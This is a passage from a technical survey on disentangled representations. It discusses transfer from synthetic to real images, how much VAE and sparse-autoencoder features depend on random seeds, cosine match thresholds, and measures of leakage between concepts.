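A researcher can train an encoder on synthetic images with known factors and then apply it to photographs. Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, did this with VAEs trained on pairs of images that differ in one factor. They then fine-tuned the models on the new images without labels. They measured how accurately a classifier could identify each factor from all the codes, which they call explicitness, and from the single best code. The table shows results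 for models trained on dSprites with coloured shapes, before and after fine-tuning.

| New images | Accuracy, all codes | Accuracy, best code | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shapes on noisy backgrounds | 21% → 42% | 18% → 32% | 0.05 → 0.08 |
| Shapes3D | 55% → 72% | 40% → 46% | 0.14 → 0.21 |
| Coil100 (photographs of objects on a turntable) | 25% → 35% | 15% → 15% | 0.10 → 0.12 |
| RGB-D Objects (photographs of household objects) | 50% → 51% | 29% → 29% | 0.08 → 0.06 |

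The rows have different factors, so their accuracies are not directly comparable, but fine-tuning did not improve the accuracy of the best single code on either set of photographs. Dapueto and colleagues conclude that explicitness usually carries over to real images, while modularity and compactness decline. The decline in modularity is a problem for interpretability, because attaching a meaning to each code depends on it.

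For example, a classifier given all the codes identified the object category in RGB-D Objects 86 per cent of the time, but only 37 per cent when given the best single code. Part of this gap is expected because 51 unordered categories don't fit naturally on one numerical scale. The test also used just one object per category, so the 86 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Accuracy on the objects' pose, which had 263 possible values, was no better than chance.

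DCI-D sometimes fell after fine-tuning in Dapueto and colleagues' experiments, although they write that fine-tuning never does any harm. It fell slightly on RGB-D Objects, and from 0.10 to 0.05 when they moved models from black-and-white silhouettes of the Coil100 objects to the colour photographs.

Surprisingly, DCI-D before fine-tuning was lower on the same synthetic shapes with random noise behind them (first row of the table) than on either set of photographs. Some of the apparent gap between synthetic and real images may therefore be a gap between clean and noisy images, which fits the diagnosis for the contrastive method in the light tunnel.

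*Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) is a follow-up that applies the method to a field where it could be useful. It describes training a model on a textured version of dSprites and transferring it to microscope images, and reports good disentanglement. No one can fully check this result because the factors of those images are unknown or only partly known.

### Realistic scenes from a simulator

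Simulators can make images much more complex while still recording every factor. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built 24 detailed scenes of human figures in rooms, physical experiments, robots and traffic. They tested four methods of causal representation learning on three of the physics scenes. A network trained on the true factors reached an average MCC of 0.99, so the factors were recoverable.

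| Method | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the methods kept most of the information about the factors but did not put each factor in its own code. The multiview and contrastive methods are only guaranteed to recover factors as a group, so their low MCC is consistent with that guarantee. Sufficient Change is meant to recover each factor separately, but it needs more than twice as many conditions as there are varying factors, and these scenes had only four. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of one scene with enough conditions, Sufficient Change's MCC clearly improved.

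Later results show the same pattern. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) reports MCCs between 0.16 and 0.62 and R² between 0.80 and 0.94 for contrastive and prototype-based learning on two CausalVerse scenes.

Small visual details are also hard to capture. In an interview for MBZUAI's *Causality meets reality*, a CausalVerse researcher called the resolution of objects a critical challenge. Dittadi and colleagues found that the cube's rotation and the finger's lower joint were the hardest factors to capture, probably because they change few pixels and so barely affect the reconstruction error.

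### What makes synthetic data too easy

| Dataset | Independent factors | Camera noise | All varying factors recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | yes | no | yes |
| MPI3D photographs | yes | yes | yes |
| CausalVerse | no | no | yes |
| Light tunnel | no | yes | yes |
| RGB-D Objects | no | yes | no |

Independence between factors has the best-studied effects. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on standard datasets altered to correlate pairs of factors. They illustrate the problem with people's height and foot length. A VAE's reference distribution treats the codes as independent. If height and foot length each had their own code, the model would assign too much probability to tall people with tiny feet, and so would fit the data poorly. It can fit better with one code for overall size and another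 for how much foot length differs from what is usual at that size.

Träuble and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, a model can match the data perfectly only if its codes are entangled. This is worse than in Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem, where entangled codes fit the data just as well as disentangled ones.

In Shapes3D, a score for entanglement between object size and camera angle rose from 0.08 when the two factors were uncorrelated to 0.38 when their correlation was strongest. The typical score for uncorrelated pairs of factors stayed at about 0.09. On MPI3D the rise was much smaller, from 0.16 to 0.20. Correcting the codes with 100 labelled examples lowered the Shapes3D score from 0.38 to 0.17, and training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often gave a perfect DCI-D score despite the correlation.

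A newer method seems to handle correlated factors without labels. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that DCI-D on Shapes3D fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80 when one to three pairs of factors were correlated. The paper describes this as a correlation of 0.1, but its table gives σ = 0.1. If σ means the same as in Träuble and colleagues' work, where smaller values mean stronger correlation, the test was much harder than one with a correlation of 0.1. The result is also based on three seeds and an overall score, and Träuble and colleagues found that overall scores can hide entanglement between one pair of factors.

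Most synthetic images, even very realistic ones, lack noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CausalVerse has no natural sensor noise, so tests on its scenes could not have revealed the problem that Gamella and colleagues suspect in the contrastive method.

A complete list of factors makes both learning and scoring easier. In RGB-D Objects, the background and lighting vary but are unrecorded. A code that followed the lighting perfectly would not raise the score, and any link between lighting and a recorded factor would look like leakage. Dapueto and colleagues found that modularity and compactness transferred worse when the photographs had unrecorded factors like these.

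Benchmarks such as Shapes3D and MPI3D also include every combination of factors equally often, which becomes impractical as scenes become more detailed. The robot finger dataset has about 1.5 billion possible combinations, and its million simulated images cover less than 0.1 per cent of them. In real datasets, some combinations are common and others almost never occur.

*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) uses a test that needs only a few labelled attributes. It trains a model on data in which two attributes are correlated, then measures the model's accuracy on data where the correlation is the same, absent or reversed. If accuracy falls sharply in the reversed case, the model was using one attribute to predict the other. Stable accuracy is weaker evidence of disentanglement, because a group of codes may not depend on an attribute even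 if each code in the group mixes several other factors.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

Gamella and colleagues write that "only a negative result is truly informative". A made-up example shows how far this is right. Suppose a researcher thinks a method has a 50 per cent chance of working in a real application. The method has a 95 per cent chance of passing an easier test if it would work in the application, and a 60 per cent chance if it wouldn't. A pass then raises the researcher's estimate from 50 to 61 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 11 per cent.

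Incidental problems weaken this argument. If bugs and bad settings spoil 30 per cent of all tests, regardless of whether the method is good, the chance that it is good is still 61 per cent after a pass, but 37 per cent instead of 11 after a failure. The simulated copy of the tunnel helps detect such problems. The contrastive method worked on the copy, which makes a bug less likely and its failure on real images stronger evidence against it. CITRIS failed on both datasets, which is weaker evidence about whether its theory suits real images, but still a reason to doubt the available software.

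As with SynthSAEBench, a failure is evidence against a method only if the intended application shares the test's difficulties. The contrastive method might work with an instrument that has very little noise, but anyone who expects it to work with a noisy camera now has to show that it does.

The method reached an MCC of 0.891 on simulated images, but this score did not carry over to the real tunnel, even though the simulator had the same five factors and causal structure and its images looked much like the photographs. Success on synthetic data is good evidence only that a method works when its assumptions hold.

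Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have not had a comparable test, because no one has a list of a large language model's true features. SynthSAEBench reproduces some patterns seen in language models, but researchers can't measure how much of an SAE's score on it would carry over to a real model.

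## How much of what is learned depends on the random seed?

A researcher who has no list of true factors can still train the same model twice and compare the results. The first large-scale comparisons of this kind used image models and datasets with known factors, so researchers could measure both how good each run was and how much the runs differed.

### Twelve thousand image models

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE on each of seven datasets. They used six regularization strengths for each kind (for the β-VAE, six values of β) and 50 random seeds for each strength, which made 12,600 models in total. Every model had the same network architecture and optimizer, and the researchers fixed the design in advance.

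They then tried to predict each model's disentanglement score from its settings. The method alone explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores, on average, and the method and regularization strength together explained 59 per cent. They attribute the other 41 per cent to the seed, although that share also includes any noise in the metrics. A good run with a bad setting often beat a bad run with a good setting.

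"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" concludes that random seeds and settings matter more than the choice of method. This result depends partly on what the study varied, since six similar methods will differ less than six dissimilar ones, and a wider range of regularization strengths would probably have had a larger effect. Even with the best method and strength, whether a run turns out well still depends on the seed.

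Good runs are also hard to identify without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free measures showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Borrowing settings from a labelled dataset helped a little. The table shows how often settings chosen with one metric and dataset, when tested with a new seed, did at least as well as a randomly chosen model.

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
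|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The right-hand column applies to users with unlabelled data, and its results are only slightly better than a coin toss. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues added an eighth dataset, bringing the total to more than 14,000 models, and got almost the same figures.

### Ranking models by agreement

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) proposed choosing models by how well they agree with one another. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) points out that this method assumes both that disentangled models learn the same codes, apart from their order and signs, and that entangled models differ from one another.

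The method compares each model with others that have the same settings but different seeds. For each pair of models, it builds a table of the similarities between their codes over the same images. Each code that carries information then gets the score

r² / (sum of the similarities in its row or column),

where r is its largest similarity. The pair's score is the average over these codes, and a model's score is the median over its pairs. If correlation is the measure of similarity, two clean runs on the disc example score 1. A clean run and a run rotated by 45 degrees score only 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35, because every similarity is 0.71.

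Duan and colleagues tested this on 5,400 models. On dSprites and Shapes3D, their score, which measures agreement between runs, had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with four label-based metrics, or 0.60 when they compared models across all settings. The label-based metrics correlated with one another at 0.67 on average, so the score was nearly as informative as another label-based metric. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) later used the same score to select models of language-model activations, and reports that the score typically correlates with MCC.

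Duan and colleagues describe limits of the approach. A single good model among bad ones gets a low score because no other model matches it. The score also doesn't penalize missing factors, and models that capture only some factors often score higher than models that capture all of them.

### Sparse autoencoders trained twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 codes each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They paired the codes one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a code as shared if both pairings matched it to the same code and both cosines were at least 0.7.

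Two SAEs trained on Pythia with different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their codes. After seven more were trained, about 35 per cent of the codes in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 codes on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, the shared fraction was 30 per cent. This SAE was also larger, and larger SAEs shared fewer codes on Pythia, so the size of the language model may not explain the lower figure.

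The overlap between seeds also depended on the SAE's design and training. On GPT-2, standard ReLU SAEs shared more codes across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even with the same number of active codes. Allowing more active codes reduced the overlap on Pythia, while longer training increased it.

Codes that appear in only one run can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each code, then tested how well the explanation predicted where the code fires. Explanations of shared codes predicted this better on average, but many unshared codes also had good explanations. One unshared code fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. A network may therefore represent a concept even if a researcher doesn't find it in one SAE.

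### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Two runs can show that a code failed to reappear once, but not how often it would. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this probability by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 codes, with 64 active at a time. They took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its codes in the other 95. A code counts as reappearing in another SAE if any decoder direction there has a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own:

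reappearance probability ≈ (number of SAEs with a match) / 95.

The average was about 0.75, but the distribution has two peaks, a large one near 1 and a smaller one near 0. Gerasimov and colleagues call a code stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. In their tables, 45 to 52 per cent of codes are stable and 8 to 10 per cent are unstable for this layer and dictionary size. About 40 per cent of codes lie in between, many of them close to the upper cut-off.

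They also compared SAE designs on the same layer. Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active codes.

| Design (active codes per input) | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU (62) | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK (64) | 0.88 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU (58) | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK (32) | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK (64) | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

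The standard design was the most stable but had the worst reconstructions. In TopK SAEs, allowing more active codes improved reconstruction but made the codes less stable. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much steeper drop in stability on Pythia-70M. With 64 active codes, 64 per cent of all codes had a match in both of two other runs, compared with 56 per cent with 128 active codes and 3 per cent with 256. Many codes never fired with 256 active codes, but only about 16 per cent of those that did were stable. The layer has 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active codes is barely sparse and can reconstruct the same activation in many ways.

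When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for longer, increasing the data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

### What unstable codes contribute

The same researchers tested how much the unstable codes matter by setting some codes to zero. They first set N randomly chosen stable codes to zero and measured how much the explained variance fell. They also put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then repeated the test with unstable codes, using 4N of them because they fire less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable codes.

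Removing the stable codes did much more damage on both measures. The factor of four is larger than the difference in firing rates, which is a factor of about 2.4, so the rates alone can't explain the result. But the test averages over ordinary text, so a code that matters only in rare situations would have little effect on the average, even if it was very important in those situations.

Unstable codes also tended to respond to spelling more than to meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic explanations of unstable codes and 11 per cent of those of stable codes, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent of the explanations of unstable codes and 32 per cent of those of stable codes.

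### Different codes in the same subspace

Two runs can capture the same information even if a code from one doesn't reappear in the other, just as the rotated disc codes keep position and brightness but mix them. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of this in the decoder directions. They used effective rank to measure how many of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations the directions spread over. The result was 59 to 65 per cent for the unstable directions, compared with about 80 per cent for equally large sets of stable ones. The main subspace of the unstable directions in one run also captured the unstable directions of other runs nearly as well as their own main subspaces did.

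This suggests that runs often learn different axes for a shared subspace. But that subspace has 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of the squared length of a typical direction, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable.

To show that a shared subspace can cause instability, they built a synthetic dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 unrelated features in almost every run, but codes for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time. However, the subspaces the SAEs learned for those 20 were more similar across runs than would be expected by chance.

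The explanation is probably incomplete, even for this example. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so a random direction in a plane matches a given one about 25 per cent of the time. If each run had learned 20 directions scattered around the plane, almost every code would have had a match. So the codes must have bunched in a few directions or pointed partly out of the plane.

The data also contained more information about the 20 features than the SAEs used. When only one of the 20 was active, the researchers could subtract the reconstruction of the other features, and the remainder showed roughly the active feature's direction. Clustering these remainders partly recovered the individual features. The instability in this example therefore comes at least partly from the SAE, not from a lack of evidence in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable code in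 a real model arises from a shared subspace.

### What a threshold of 0.7 means

Stability figures depend on what counts as a match. Suppose that one run learns k features as separate directions **f**₁, …, **f**ₖ, all of length 1 and at right angles. Another run learns a direction spread equally over them:

**u** = (**f**₁ + … + **f**ₖ)/√k.

The cosine between **u** and each feature is 1/√k. This is 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four, so **u** falls below a threshold of 0.7 when k is 3 or more.

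With four features, the second run could learn four orthogonal directions: ½(**f**₁ + **f**₂ + **f**₃ + **f**₄), ½(**f**₁ + **f**₂ − **f**₃ − **f**₄) and two more with the signs arranged differently. No cosine between directions from the two runs would exceed 0.5, so none would match under the rule, although both sets span the same subspace. The opposite error occurs with two features, where directions rotated by 45 degrees count as matches although each is an equal mixture of both features.

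Paulo and Belrose chose 0.7 because it separated the two groups that the cosines in their data formed, one of close matches and one of poor ones. Later studies mostly took the number from earlier papers. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose. Lim and colleagues follow Gerasimov and colleagues, who in turn cite Leask and colleagues. Leask and colleagues had used 0.7 for a different purpose, which was to decide whether a code in a larger SAE was new.

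Factor analysis, which psychologists use to find common factors behind test answers, has a similar problem. They often compare factors from two samples with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which has the same formula as the cosine. In 2006, Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge proposed reading values from 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and values of 0.95 or more as equality.

| Cut-off | Angle | Squared length in common | Interpretation |
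|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 46° | 49% | a match, in SAE studies |
| 0.85 | 32° | 72% | fair similarity, in factor analysis |
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% | equality, in factor analysis |

Chance agreement is a greater risk when comparing factors than when comparing SAE directions. Two factors measured with a dozen test questions can look similar by accident, especially if most of their loadings are positive. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.04. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one SAE's dictionary, none of its directions reached a cosine of 0.7 with any direction in the other dictionary. The 0.7 threshold therefore rules out chance, but it doesn't show that two codes stand for the same thing.

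Checking when matched codes fire helps show how close the matches are. With 64 active codes, Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched codes, compared with a median of at most 0.03 for each code's second-best match. Most matches in their SAEs were therefore much closer than the threshold requires. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, raising the threshold lowered the share of stable codes for every design but did not change the designs' ranking. Comparisons between designs are therefore safer than a claim that half of an SAE's codes are stable, since that share depends on the threshold.

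### How many runs are enough?

If a code reappears in any given run with probability p, it reappears in all of three further runs with probability p³. This is 0.05 for p = 0.37, so 0.37 is the lower limit on p at 95 per cent confidence (one-sided), and three reappearances in three runs are still compatible with a code that usually fails to reappear. The table gives the lower limit for other numbers of runs.

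| Further runs, all with a match | Lowest compatible probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0.97 |

A code must reappear in 59 runs in a row to support a claim that it reappears at least 95 per cent of the time. Lim and colleagues based most of their labels on two further runs, so the labels are weak evidence about any single code, although the percentages over thousands of codes are much more precise.

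Knowing how often other codes reappear can help in judging whether a given code always does. As a rough illustration, suppose that 52 per cent of codes always reappear, 10 per cent never do, and the remaining 38 per cent do so with probability 0.6. The average probability of reappearing is then 0.75, as on GPT-2. Of the codes found in all of three further runs, 86 per cent would be ones that always reappear. This calculation is valid only for SAEs whose codes have a similar distribution, and establishing that requires training many of them first.

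Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes codes easier to match. The published figures therefore measure dependence on the starting weights, and the runs could differ more if the data order also changed.

### Should researchers insist on consistency?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat agreement between runs as an essential test of an SAE. If codes change from run to run, other researchers can't replicate findings about them, and someone has to interpret the codes again after each training run. Song and colleagues also object that researchers assume a feature is well defined when they use it for purposes such as steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering the feature.

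Song and colleagues measure agreement by applying the cosine-based MCC described earlier to the codes of two SAEs. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80, which they present as evidence against the pessimism of Paulo and Belrose. But an average cosine of 0.80 isn't directly comparable with a shared fraction of 42 per cent. Lim and colleagues' SAEs for the same model also had an average best-match cosine of 0.80, and 67 per cent of their codes had a match above 0.7 in both other runs. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave each design its highest agreement, so 0.80 is what an SAE can reach after tuning. Agreement averaged only 0.51 for the 127 rarest codes, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most common.

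They support their case with a theorem from dictionary learning, which says that sparse data can determine a dictionary up to reordering and rescaling. For m codes with k active at a time, this is guaranteed if the data include a suitable set of k × C(m, k)² examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k codes from m. Their first synthetic test had m = 16 and k = 3, which gives 940,800 examples. They used only 50,000, and TopK SAEs still recovered the features with an MCC of 0.97, so the test needed far less data than the guarantee requires. For 16,384 codes with 64 active, the required number of examples has more than 360 digits, so we can't use the theorem to conclude that an SAE trained on a language model will converge to a unique dictionary.

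Results also differ on which design is the most consistent. Song and colleagues found more agreement for TopK than for standard SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many rare codes, which lowered their average agreement, but differences in training and tuning may also have contributed to the conflicting results.

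Paulo and Belrose view an SAE as giving a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a universal list of the features a network uses. They point out that the training objective has many local optima. Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable.

How much consistency across seeds matters depends on the claim. A researcher can directly test whether changing activations along a certain direction makes a model refuse requests, even if no other SAE contains that direction. But if a second run gives a different list of features, this seriously undermines a claim to have listed all of a network's features or to have shown that it lacks a particular feature.

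Consistency may not require much worse reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the codes from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 codes that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. However, this method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

### When agreement comes from a shared bias

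Runs that differ only in their seed still share a training objective, a network design and data, and any of these can push every run towards the same wrong answer. Using the same seed every time, even by accident, can make the runs agree perfectly without showing that their answer is correct. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, had started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed explains why another team succeeded in matching codes between layers.

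The objective itself can also make runs agree. In the earlier example of feature absorption, the solution with the lowest loss merges "animal" into the "dog" code. If every run finds this solution, the average cosine between runs is 1. But the merged code has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true "dog" direction, so the MCC with the true features is 0.85. Song and colleagues describe agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on recovery of the true features, but in this example agreement is higher than recovery. Their tests used synthetic features without the parent–child relation that causes absorption.

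Runs can also disagree even when each recovers the true features well. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 codes for 80 features, its MCC with the true features was 0.95, but the average agreement between runs was only 0.77. The runs used their spare codes differently.

Duan and colleagues explain the agreement between good VAE runs partly by a bias the runs share. They rely on an analysis by Rolinek and colleagues, which found that VAEs tend to separate factors by how much each one changes the image, much as principal component analysis separates directions by variance. If the true factors differ from the ones this bias favors, the runs may agree on the wrong factors.

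Gerasimov and colleagues ruled out one kind of shared bias by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same text and SAE design as before. If the text and design had produced the agreement by themselves, the codes should have remained stable, but the share of stable codes collapsed, although automatic explanations of the codes could still score well. The agreement on the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on something the network learned. This control can't detect absorption, however, because absorption requires real features as well as a biased objective. A researcher could test for absorption by changing the objective along with the seed, for example by checking whether a "dog" code found by TopK SAEs points in the same direction in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption.

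## How much leakage between factors can be tolerated?

A code that reappears in every training run can still contain a little information about another factor. How much this leakage matters depends on its type, its size and how someone plans to use the code.

### Reading a code and changing a code

Informational leakage means that a code helps predict another factor even when the value of its own factor is already known. Causal leakage means that changing the code also changes another factor's effect on an image or a network's output.

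In the nearly clean disc representation, each code has only one of these faults. The position code, c₁ = p + 0.1b, has informational leakage because it contains some brightness. It has no causal leakage, because raising c₁ while holding c₂ fixed moves the disc without changing its brightness. The brightness code, c₂, equals brightness exactly, but it has causal leakage because raising it also moves the disc, as we saw earlier. A researcher who only compared codes with factors would find the fault in c₁ but miss the one in c₂, and would then move the disc unintentionally when editing c₂.

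Correlation between factors in the data can look like leakage even when the code has no flaw. Tall people tend to have long feet, so even a perfect code for height helps to predict foot length.

### One leak of 0.1, and a hundred of them

Suppose two factors, z₁ and z₂, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and a code equals z₁ + 0.1z₂. The code's variance is 1 + 0.01 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.11, and its covariance with z₂ is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Its correlation with z₂ is therefore 0.6/√1.11, or about 0.57.

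A perfect code for z₁ would already have a correlation of 0.50 with z₂, so this leak is less serious than it looks. To find what z₂ adds on its own, we remove the part of it that z₁ predicts. The remainder has variance 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 and enters the code with a weight of 0.1, so it contributes 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075, or about 0.7 per cent of the code's variance.

The same leak can therefore look very different depending on how a researcher reports it. Squaring the correlation gives 32 per cent shared variance, subtracting the 25 per cent that a perfect code would share leaves about 7 per cent, and holding z₁ fixed gives 0.7 per cent.

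Small leaks can also add up. Suppose a code contains z₁ plus 0.1 of each of 100 other factors, all independent with variance 1. Each of the others supplies only 0.5 per cent of the code's variance and has a correlation of 0.07 with the code, which most researchers would ignore. Together they supply 100 × 0.01 = 1 unit of variance, as much as z₁, so half of the code's variance is leakage. If each pair of the 100 factors had a correlation of 0.1, together they would supply 92 per cent of the code's variance.

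Variance can overstate the problem when factors are sparse, as researchers believe features in language models are. Suppose each of the 101 factors is either 0 or 1 and is on for 1 input in 100. Leakage still makes up half of the variance. But the code is at least 1 whenever z₁ is on, and when z₁ is off, the code exceeds 0.5 only if six or more of the other factors are on together. A detector that fires above 0.5 would catch every appearance of z₁, and about 95 per cent of its firings would be correct.

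### Testing for leaks with T-MEX

Yao and colleagues introduced T-MEX to check for informational leakage. The researcher first makes a table of ones and zeros showing which factors each code should depend on. A statistical test then checks, for every pair of code and factor, whether the code still depends on that factor once all the other factors are known. The results fill a second table, and T-MEX is the number of cells in which the two tables differ.

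A perfect code for z₁ passes even if z₁ and z₂ are correlated, because z₂ gives no further information about the code once z₁ is known. The code z₁ + 0.1z₂ fails because it still varies with z₂ when z₁ is held fixed.

Even a correct encoder will have an expected score slightly above zero. If each test gives a false alarm with probability α and detects a real dependence with probability β, the expected score is at most

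α × (number of zeros in the expected table) + (1 − β) × (number of ones).

Yao and colleagues applied the test to the encoder described earlier, which had R² scores of 0.75 and 0.80 for two factors it did not capture. Its average T-MEX was 0.12, close to the 0.10 expected from two tests that each have a 5 per cent false alarm rate. They then deliberately mixed those two factors into the code. T-MEX rose to 2.00, the correct number of leaks. R² for the two factors fell to 0.54 and 0.66, which would have wrongly suggested that leakage had decreased.

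They also tried T-MEX on a real experiment, in which biologists filmed groups of three ants to see whether a treatment changed how often the ants groomed. A code for grooming that also responds directly to the treatment would bias the estimated effect. The team trained 2,400 models and kept those that recognized grooming with more than 80 per cent accuracy. On average, models with a T-MEX of 1 gave more biased estimates than models with a T-MEX of 0.

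But T-MEX counts leaks without measuring their size, and with enough data the test will detect any nonzero leak. Suppose a code equals z₁ + εz₂ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two factors are independent with variance 1. The table shows roughly how many samples a standard test at the 5 per cent level needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the leak.

| Leak (ε) | Share of the code's variance | Samples needed |
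|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 200 |
| 0.01 | 0.008% | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.00008% | 2 million |

A significance test can detect a leak ten times smaller if it has a hundred times as much data. A significant result from two million samples may therefore reflect a leak too small to matter, while a test on 100 samples may miss a large one. It is more useful to estimate the leak's size with a margin of error and check whether the upper end of that range is below a tolerance chosen in advance.

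False alarms also become a problem with many codes. With 100 codes and 100 factors, a perfect encoder has 9,900 cells that should be zero, and testing each at the 5 per cent level would produce about 495 false mismatches. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests when all the tests use the same data.

### Leakage through named concepts

The fullest debate about tolerating leakage concerns concept bottleneck models. Researchers train these networks on examples labelled with named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and size. The network first predicts the concepts, then uses only those predictions to choose a final label, such as the species. A person can correct a wrong concept prediction, and the network then updates the final label.

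Leakage can undermine this design even when the network predicts every concept correctly. Suppose the label is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present, and each concept is independently present half the time. The network gives the first concept a score of 0.9 when it is present, 0.4 when only the second is present, and 0.1 when both are absent. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network's prediction of the first concept is always correct. But the score also reveals the label, so the final step could ignore the second concept and answer "yes" whenever the first score is above 0.25. If a user then replaces the score of 0.4 with the true value, 0, the answer changes from a correct "yes" to an incorrect "no". This would happen on a quarter of all inputs.

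Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores for such leaks. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more a concept's code reveals about the label than the true concept does. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more two codes reveal about each other than the two true concepts do. If y is the label, zᵢ the true value of concept i and cᵢ its code, then

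CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(cᵢ; y) − I(zᵢ; y)] / H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) − I(zᵢ; zⱼ)/√(H(zᵢ)H(zⱼ))),

where I is mutual information and H is entropy, as in the mutual information gap. The subtraction accounts for relationships already in the data. In the example, the true first concept removes 38 per cent of the uncertainty about the label and its code removes all of it, so CTL is 0.62. If the second concept's code is clean, ICL is 0.41.

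Subtraction can miss a leak when the code is a poor measure of its own concept, because the lost information cancels the leaked information. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) avoid this by measuring how much information the codes add about the label once all the true concepts are known, I(y; c | z). They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the codes, then comparing their errors. In synthetic tests, the estimates generally fell as the researchers reduced the leak, but they depended on the type of classifier and were sometimes negative, which the true quantity can't be.

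### The case for reducing leakage

Parisini and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy scores can miss severe leakage. They trained two models on a task built from Shapes3D, and both reached 100 per cent accuracy on the concepts and on the label. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's label accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, while the other's fell by 67 percentage points.

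They repeated this test with many models in eight settings built from five datasets. CTL was higher in models whose accuracy fell more, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score.

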